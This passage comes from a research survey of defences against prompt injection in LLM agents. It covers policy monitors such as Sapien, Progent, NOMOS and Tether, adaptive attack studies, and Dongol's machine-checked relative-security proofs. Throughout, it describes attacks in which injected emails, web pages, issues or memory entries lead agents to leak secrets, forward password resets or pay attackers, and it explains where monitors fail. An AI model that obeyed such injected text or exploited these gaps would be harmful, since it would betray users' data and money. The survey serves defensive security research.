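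The original example has no attacker. Suppose that one of the search results contains text that makes the agent try to forward message 4, a password reset email, to a stranger:

| Call the agent proposes | Decision | Possibilities the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" (result 1) | Allowed | Result 1 is `inv`, or result 1 is `bob` |
| Search for "Acme" (result 2) | Allowed | Results 1 and 2 are `inv` and `bob`, or the reverse |
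| Forward message 4 to a stranger | Refused | No change |
| Forward message 9, the invoice | Allowed | Result 2 is `inv` and result 1 is `bob` |
| Reply to message 7, from Bob | Allowed | Both jobs are complete |

Message 4 is not an Acme invoice under either possibility, so no transition fits the injected call. The refusal leaves the automaton's state unchanged. The agent receives a note of which check failed and can carry on with the invoice. A call to `send_money` would fail at any point because the pattern does not contain that tool. Even a second attempt to forward the genuine invoice would fail, because that branch of the pattern is finished.

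If the function looks only for the word "Acme", a forged invoice will still pass, and accounting may pay it. The attacker can also try to influence what the agent writes to Bob. Code cannot judge whether a reply is honest, so a Sapien policy can ask a separate model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email fairly summarizes a document. Injected text might fool that model too, but the question can only add a restriction, so a wrong answer does not permit any other call.

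Some requests tell the agent to do what outside content says, such as the jobs on a web page's to-do list. CaMeL's planner could not handle these requests in advance. Sapien's policy can leave a gap after the step that fetches the page. When the agent reaches the gap, the model reads the list and writes a further policy for the jobs on it. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the page, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, but if strangers can edit the page, they can write part of the policy.

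### What Sapien blocks

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants. The result therefore does not depend on the model resisting the attack, whereas most tests of defences plant attack text and count how often the agent obeys. The test used for the bill and refund workflows is similar.

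The evaluation used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools. For comparison, a model wrote a plain list of allowed tools for each request.

| Share of attacks ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range across four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, range across four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

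On AgentDojo, the list provides most of the protection, because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. The Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools, so Sapien's checks on order and arguments matter much more there. But the researchers wrote those attack goals themselves, and a different set might give a different rate. They also settled some cases by hand when automatic checks were inconclusive, so the figures are not proofs.

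About 82% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, such as what the agent wrote in a file or message. Most of the others on Toolathlon were possible because of loose policies, such as one that specified the right folder but not the right file.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. Without attacks, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. Tasks often failed because the policy writer had guessed wrongly about unseen data. In one case, the policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the name in the database was "London Luxury". Sapien also made short tasks much slower. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared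 with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's on AgentDyn, but Tiffany and colleagues did not test Sapien on that benchmark, so the results are not directly comparable. The team also removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, because checking the tool's arguments cannot show what the code will do.

### Four other designs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about single calls, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns an organisation's written policy into similar rules. Agenra adds permissions that calls use up, as in the example with two files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks what a coding agent's commands do to files and the network.

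| System | Who writes the policy | What a proof or solver establishes | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | A model, from the user's request | Nothing | The model that writes the policy, and the tools |
| Progent | A model, which also updates it during the run | Permissions cannot grow without approval | The first policy, and whoever approves additions |
| NOMOS | People write it in prose and a model extracts rules | Nothing, though code checks the rules for defects | The prose policy, and the meaning of the extracted rules |
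| Agenra | The application's developer | Properties of the checking code, and that approved changes keep old workflows working | The Python code around the checker, the data labels and the tools |
| Tether | The developer or user | The policy meets stated goals, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file | The operating system, and the software that works out what each command did |

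Agenra and Tether both use Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. In one of Agenra's examples, an agent must send a report to Alice. The policy requires the text to come from a function that removes private fields, and the address to come from the company directory. It allows one attempt, which counts even if the mail server fails. Raising the limit to two would keep every existing workflow working but would also let the agent send the report twice. So a proof that existing workflows still work after a change does not show that the change is safe. And if someone has tampered with the directory, even a monitor that works correctly will make the agent use the wrong address.

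Tether addresses the problem that Sapien avoided by removing the Python tool. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory into the same file, and uploads it again with an identical command, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the file now carries the inventory's label.

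In tests on two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack in scope but also stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes actions that Tether cannot trace, such as database queries, although Tether can block those actions entirely. It also excludes attacks that depend only on meaning, which were the largest group of attacks that Sapien failed to block.

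### When a model writes the policy

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, so a mistake in the policy becomes a reliable hole or a reliable obstacle. Progent has the most direct safeguard against a policy writer that reads hostile text. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′ after a tool result, the software applies it automatically only if

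A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the new policy allows more than the old one. If it does, as when an email tricks the model into adding `send_email`, somebody has to approve the new policy.

The solver cannot determine whether an addition is legitimate; only the person approving it can. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the jobs in an email from Alice, and those jobs need three more tools. The agent later reads a hostile email that would add a fourth. The condition also does not check the first policy, which may already be too broad.

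This affects how to read Progent's best-known result, a fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every addition, so the guarantee about growing permissions never stopped anything. The low rate came from code enforcing the fairly narrow policies that the model wrote. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when they kept the first policy fixed throughout, and never when a careful person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates were additions, so reviewing them might be manageable. They left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, much as the kettle seller did, because Progent is not meant to stop these.

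A policy writer can also fail because the user's request omits an important detail. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open model, and attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two requests to pay a bill. Neither request gave the payee's account number, so a policy written from the request could not restrict that number.

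NOMOS instead used a rule from the bank's written policy that allows payments only to people the user has named or has paid before. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 trials, though in eight of them the agent made the injected payment to one of the user's earlier payees. The rule also blocked payment of one legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Without attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with NOMOS, 62.5% with Progent and 79.2% with neither. Yu and colleagues work for the company that built NOMOS, so an independent comparison would be useful.

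Models that write policies make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In NOMOS, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two that perform the login. Ordinary code caught this by comparing the rules with the list of tools. Such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. They can find rules that cannot work, but they can't detect a workable rule that allows too much.

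A formally checked policy can still depend on a model for the facts it tests. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules, a solver looks for cases in which they break stated safety requirements, and an administrator confirms the rules before anyone uses the system. During a run, a model fills in some of the facts that the rules test, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If hostile text leads the model to record "trusted", the system applies the rules correctly to a false record. The refund agent failed in the same way when its model wrote "verified".

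### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Progent's main result comes from AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack aimed at the model that updates the policy. They again approved every addition to the policy, and attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues put the success rates in those tests at about 0.5% to 4.2%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the policy writer. Their own attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved, in the hope that the policy writer would allow it. The table gives averages over three runs:

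| Attack success | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording was also less likely to influence the agent, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence. On banking, however, the success rate nearly doubled. That rise is larger than either of the standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3 points), although they dismiss it as within one standard deviation.

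The experiment covers one model, one attack template and eight user tasks from each environment. The researchers state these limits openly, but they work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds products on this kind of defence. They did not test an attack that uses only calls the policy already allows, and they name this as the next experiment. It is probably the most important experiment to run, because the bill payments in Yu and colleagues' test failed in that way. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

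Defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text have done far worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The attackers repeatedly proposed text, scored the result and revised the text, using automatic search, models trained to write attacks, and a competition with over 500 people.

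Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two methods that mark or repeat trusted text in the prompt went from as little as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95%.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four filters that scan for hostile text failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
- MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that both runs make. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

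On a selected set of cases, automatic search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

None of the 12 defenses checked tool calls against a policy, so the study does not show that Progent or Sapien would fail. It does show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. Sapien's analysis avoids part of this problem because it assumes the attacker already controls the agent, so better wording would not help the attacker. But it also assumes that the first policy accurately reflects the request.

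### Training models to resist

Unlike a monitor, training needs no policy, and it can help when the harm is in the text, such as a false summary or a misleading reply, where Sapien and Progent offer little protection. It also combines well with a monitor. In Shi and colleagues' tests without Progent, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta SecAlign. Adding Progent cut these rates to 0.5% and 0.3%.

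Results are worse when attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, compared with the 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at a hundred already given. The ten-attempt figure is close to the roughly 38% expected if each attempt were independent. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 7.9% in the *BrowseSafe++* application tests suggests that newer models may do better, though those were browser tasks and not directly comparable.

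When a monitor such as Sapien rules out 95% of attacks, the other 5% are goals that its policy does not block, not a 5% chance of success on each try. An attacker who controls the agent can reach those goals on the first attempt. Repeating an attack does not help with the goals that the policy blocks, as long as the policy and the software stay the same. But Sapien writes a new policy for each request, so an attacker who waits for many requests may eventually meet a looser one.

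In the inbox example, that policy would stop the agent from forwarding message 4 even if the attacker sent a thousand hostile emails. One of those emails could still make the agent mislead Bob, however. Preventing that depends largely on how well the model resists, so each further email gives the attacker another chance.

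## A machine-checked test of what injection adds to a fixed plan

A proof can cover every injection, unlike a test with a limited set of attacks, but it requires a precise description of the agent and the attacker. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives such proofs for agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted content. Dongol examines how much an injection lets the attacker learn beyond what the plan would have revealed anyway. The proofs were checked with Isabelle/HOL, proof-assistant software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

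### Why noninterference is too strict

Noninterference, the standard that the FIDES paper called too restrictive, goes back to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data. Let Act(t) be everything the attacker wrote that the agent read during run t, and Obs(t) everything the attacker saw, such as messages sent to them. As a formula, noninterference requires that, for any two runs t₁ and t₂,

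if Act(t₁) = Act(t₂), then Obs(t₁) = Obs(t₂)

whatever the user's data were in each run.

Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who emails to ask for a meeting. The same request gets a different reply when she is busy than when she is free, so the sender learns something about her calendar. The assistant has done exactly what Alice wanted, but it violates noninterference.

Developers can relax noninterference through declassification, in which a written policy lists what the agent may reveal. Writing a policy for each task is a lot of work for an assistant that gets new requests every day. The policy also does not describe what an injection adds.

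Suppose an attacker's email, instead of asking for a meeting, makes the model send the calendar. The attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. A simpler definition, under which an agent is insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction, would still label this agent insecure.

### Relative security

Dongol's alternative comes from work on processors that save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extract secrets through this early execution. In *Relative security*, Dongol, Griffin and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a program by whether it leaks more on such a processor than on one that runs every instruction in order.

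The test compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The reference agent still reads emails as data, so it can summarise one or decide whether it is a meeting request.

A leak is a pair of runs that lets the attacker tell two versions of the user's secrets apart. Writing Sec(t) for the secrets in run t,

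leak(t₁, t₂, σ₁, σ₂) means: Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

Let O be the real agent and V the reference agent. O is relatively secure if

for all completed runs t₁, t₂ of O and all σ₁, σ₂:
leak(t₁, t₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ V has completed runs v₁, v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂), corr(v₁, t₁) and corr(v₂, t₂)

where corr means that two runs start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs. In words, if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two versions of the user's data, the attacker could also have distinguished them without one. The task's own behaviour takes the place of a written release policy.

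Alice's assistant passes because the reference runs may contain a different email from the attacked runs, and a genuine meeting request reveals the same calendar that the injection did.

This freedom also weakens the definition. Suppose an agent holds a six-digit code and, by design, tells anyone who guesses whether the guess is right. An injection makes it send the whole code. For any two codes, some guess would distinguish them without the injection, so the agent still counts as relatively secure, even though finding the code that way would take about half a million guesses on average. Dongol therefore also defines uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's emails may depend on what the attacker wrote but not on the secrets. The agent with the code fails this stricter test.

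### Small plans that test the order of steps

In Dongol's main model, trusted software runs the plan, but the language model can also request its own tool calls. The attacker chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and at which steps it follows them. When it does, the agent makes the injected call and then resumes the plan where it left off. The call's arguments can include anything in the agent's memory.

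The simplest example is an agent that summarises an email for Alice. Its plan is to read her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, although the plan doesn't include this step. The attacker's email makes the model put the account number in a web address on the attacker's site and fetch that address. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the leak comes from the injection alone and the agent fails the test.

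In the repaired version, the monitor has a fence, a rule that revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted content. The fence revokes the fetching tool as the email arrives. The model still tries to fetch the page, the monitor refuses, and Alice gets her summary. Every step of the plan runs in order in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the model can still use tools outside the plan after reading the email.

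Marking the email as untrusted does not help in this setting, because this defence depends on how a particular model behaves, and the proof makes no assumption about that. For any reversible way of marking text, some possible model treats the marked email just as the first model treated the plain one.

The meeting assistant fails once its memory also holds a password reset code. An injection can add the code to the reply, whereas no email can make the reference agent do that. A plan for answering meeting requests doesn't need the code, so the safest order of steps never loads it. The earlier verdict on the calendar covered only the injection that Dongol modelled, and this example shows how easily that verdict could change.

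Three further plans differ only in where they put a lock, a step that stops the agent from sending messages for the rest of the run:

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Data already in memory |
| Early fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing, because the monitor refuses the message |

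The middle fence is the easiest to get wrong, because the lock has to come before the agent reads the secret that the developer had in mind. The agent may have kept other data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email. In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking code is enough, because the attacker relies on code that is already there. An injection supplies its own call, which the model may make at any point after reading it, so the lock has to be in place before the model reads the email.

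A limit on the number of messages works the same way. Suppose the agent may send only one message. If the plan sends the calendar before reading the email, the agent has already reached the limit when it reads the injection, so the monitor blocks any injected message. If the plan reads the email first, the injected message can carry the reset code, and the monitor then refuses the plan's own reply.

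### Approving a tool or an exact call

Suppose an agent reads Alice's emails one at a time, and Alice approves each reply before the agent sends it. In one design, her approval lets the agent send its next message, whatever the content. After she approves a reply but before the agent sends it, the model can follow an injected instruction and send her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so her own reply never goes out.

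In the other design, Alice approves the exact text. An injected message is sent only if it is identical to the reply she approved, so the attacker receives only that reply. Dongol proves this for every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model does not keep obeying injected instructions forever. Any workflow with an approval node has the same gap between approval and action, and tying the approval to the exact arguments makes that gap much less useful to an attacker.

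A small leak remains if the attacker can time the agent's steps. If the private data equal the approved reply, the injected message goes out one step early, so the attacker can learn whether the two are equal. Dongol therefore gives separate verdicts for event-level attackers, who see the contents and order of messages, and step-level attackers, who also see when each step happens.

### The fence theorem

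The repaired summariser is one case of a general theorem. Let R be the set of tools that an injection can call. The theorem has these conditions:

- Trusted software runs a fixed plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The monitor revokes every tool in R at the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives any of those tools back later in the run.
- Each injection is a single tool call, and the agent does not store the result.
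- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so neither a secret nor a refusal affects when it obeys.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but no refusals and no timing.

Under these conditions, every plan whose runs end is relatively secure, whichever texts the model takes for instructions and whatever schedule it follows.

The proof pairs each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Until the first untrusted read, the model has no injection to obey, so the two agents do the same things. At that read, the monitor revokes R, and from then on it refuses every injected call. A refused call doesn't change the plan's position, the plan's memory or the monitor's state, so the reference agent can wait until the real one returns to the plan. The two runs therefore contain the same secrets, emails and visible messages, and any leak in the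 real agent is also a leak in the reference agent.

This is more than relative security requires. The event-level definition compares two runs only if the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next. It can therefore miss a leak in which the agent sends a message for one value of a secret but not for another. The pairing rules out such a leak for a fence, because the real agent sends exactly what the reference agent sends. The theorem therefore also holds for the stricter, uniform version of relative security.

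The condition on single calls matters because an injection might change data instead of making a call. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back to its author. The injection makes no call but overwrites the stored email with the secret, so the plan itself sends the secret past the fence. Running the injected steps on a separate copy of the memory prevents this, but the fence then has to cover reads as well as calls.

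The fixed schedule is less realistic for a language model, which can read both the secrets and the monitor's refusals and may try something else after a refusal. The argument probably extends to such a model, since a refused call has no effect regardless of when the model makes it, but Dongol leaves that case to future work.

### What a fence costs

A fence blocks the plan's own calls as well as the attacker's. If injections can use the email-sending tool, the agent loses that tool when it reads its first email and cannot reply. An agent with a fence around payments could not book the hotel that Bob recommended.

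Dongol also models an attack reported in 2025, in which an issue on a public GitHub repository made an agent publish private data in a pull request. Revoking the tool that opens pull requests stops the attack, but the user had asked the agent to deal with the repository's issues, which may require a pull request.

With narrower tools, the fence can block less of what Alice needs. In another model, the mail server has a separate sending tool for each recipient, so the fence can revoke all of them except the one for the person Alice wants to write to. The proof then assumes that no injection makes the agent send mail to that person, which is reasonable if the attacker can't read that person's mail.

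An assistant that handles one request after another also needs its tools restored eventually. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's input, the model can follow instructions in that email. Restoring the tools only at the start of a new session, with the model's input cleared, avoids this. For an assistant that runs in an endless loop, the proof also requires that the model cannot keep following injections forever, since it would then never return to the plan.

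A session is fresh only if the model retains nothing from untrusted content. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a web page or document made the assistant save an instruction to its long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. In Dongol's model of this attack, the fence fails because it treats loading the memory as harmless. If the fence treats the memory as untrusted and revokes the tools when the assistant loads it, the theorem applies again. But an assistant that loads its memory at the start of every conversation would lose those tools almost immediately.

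### Plans with a quarantined model

In a dual LLM design, an injection can't add a call but can still produce a false answer for the plan to use. Dongol tested three such plans.

In the plan without tags, the agent reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the quarantined model to write a reply from both, and sends the reply to the attacker. The injection makes the model quote the notes in the reply. This plan fails because it leaks the notes even when it runs exactly as written.

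The next plan has the same steps but adds tags like CaMeL's labels, which mark the notes and any answer based on them as private. The monitor blocks private values from being sent to outsiders, so the plan passes the test no matter what the quarantined model writes. It also never sends an honest reply, because that reply is based on the notes too. The plan satisfies noninterference only because nothing reaches the attacker. If the attacker can see what the monitor blocked, for example in an error message, even this plan leaks.

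The third plan keeps the tags but branches on the quarantined model's answer to a question. It sends the attacker 1 on one branch and 0 on the other, and both pass the tag check because they are public constants. The injection makes the model's answer depend on the notes, so the number sent reveals one bit about them. These tags do not record why a value was sent. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them and is meant to close this channel, but Dongol does not model that mode.

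Each of these verdicts applies to one small plan. The fence theorem covers every plan in its language, but there is no equivalent theorem for plans with a quarantined model.

### Harmful actions that leak nothing

Relative security concerns only what the attacker learns. An agent that replies to every email with Alice's calendar passes even if an injection makes it reply twice, since the second reply reveals nothing new. More seriously, an agent that pays a bill and then pays the attacker also passes, because the attacker learns nothing new from the transfer.

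*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, applies the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can bring about only those sequences of trusted inputs and actions that the reference agent could also produce from the same trusted inputs. In the main example, an agent has to pay an invoice from Bob's email. The agent lacks relative integrity if text in the invoice makes it pay a second person or delete the email afterwards, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either.

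If the injected text only changes the payee, the agent passes. The reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice's payee field named the attacker, so obeying the instruction gives the attacker nothing extra. An agent that paid the forged bill from Northside Electric would pass for the same reason. The definition is consistent in allowing this, since a forged bill exploits a weakness in the plan itself, but an agent can therefore meet the definition and still pay a thief. Dongol recommends adding checks to the plan, such as a list of approved payees, and verifying them on the reference agent.

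The two properties often come apart:

| Agent or defence, with the modelled attack | Injection adds a leak | Injection adds an action |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to every email, no defence | No | Yes |
| Fence at the first untrusted read | No | No |
| May fetch only one approved web address | No | Yes |
| User approves the tool | Yes | Yes |
| User approves the exact call | No | No |
| Quarantined model without tags | Yes | No |
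| Quarantined model with tags | No | No |

The fence theorem extends to actions under similar conditions. In AgentDojo's banking attack, revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the extra payment but also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees allows the bill payment and blocks payments to the attacker's account, although an injection could still make the agent pay an approved company twice.

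An agent can pass both tests and still be vulnerable. Dongol describes a support desk that shows a quarantined model a customer's correct credential and asks whether the customer's email contains it. An injection makes the model answer yes, and the desk sends out the order details. An honest customer who knew the credential would have received the same reply, so neither the leak nor the action is new. But the same injected email works against every customer, whereas a correct credential opens only one account. The design fails a further property, relative robustness, which requires the same pair of reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions.

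Recorded games of Tensor Trust, in which players guard accounts with prompts and try to break into each other's, show that this can happen. A single 18-character input got into 43 accounts, which had 36 different access codes among them. Dongol selected those accounts because the input worked on them, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would work. The fix is to have the model only extract the credential from the email and have code compare it with the right one, much as the refund agent's guards were changed to read the shop's records.

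### What the proofs cover

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent secure relative to the reference agent, because both run under it and lose the same abilities. But adding a restriction can turn a pass into a failure. If a plan deliberately emails a secret to someone, an injection that reveals the same secret through a web request adds nothing. If the developer then blocks the email but not the web request, the injection leaks a secret that the plan no longer reveals.

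Both papers exclude agents whose model chooses every call, including those that Sapien and Progent supervise, because such agents have no plan to give to a reference agent. Dongol also excludes multi-agent systems, planner mistakes, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by an attacker, who would see the query before choosing what to send back.

The first paper gives verdicts on 25 example agents and has about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, using two of Anthropic's recent models. Isabelle checked every proof and would have rejected a faulty one, but it can't check whether the definitions describe a real agent. The examples are deliberately tiny, and nobody has yet shown that a deployed product meets the theorem's conditions. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean to prove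 integrity theorems about agents' long-term memory, has a similar gap, because people have to confirm without software that the checked model matches the one in the paper.

Machine-checked proofs about agents also differ in what they assume about the model. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, a system called Lean4Agent verifies that a workflow's steps fit together, assuming that the model does each step correctly. A successful injection breaks that assumption. Dongol's fence theorem assumes the attacker chooses how the model misbehaves, within the limits above, so it still applies when an injection succeeds.

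Derrick, Dongol and colleagues published the general theory of relative security in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Relative Security* (2025). Its application to prompt injection is much newer. A limited search found no response to this application from other researchers and only one work that builds on it, a follow-up by Dongol.
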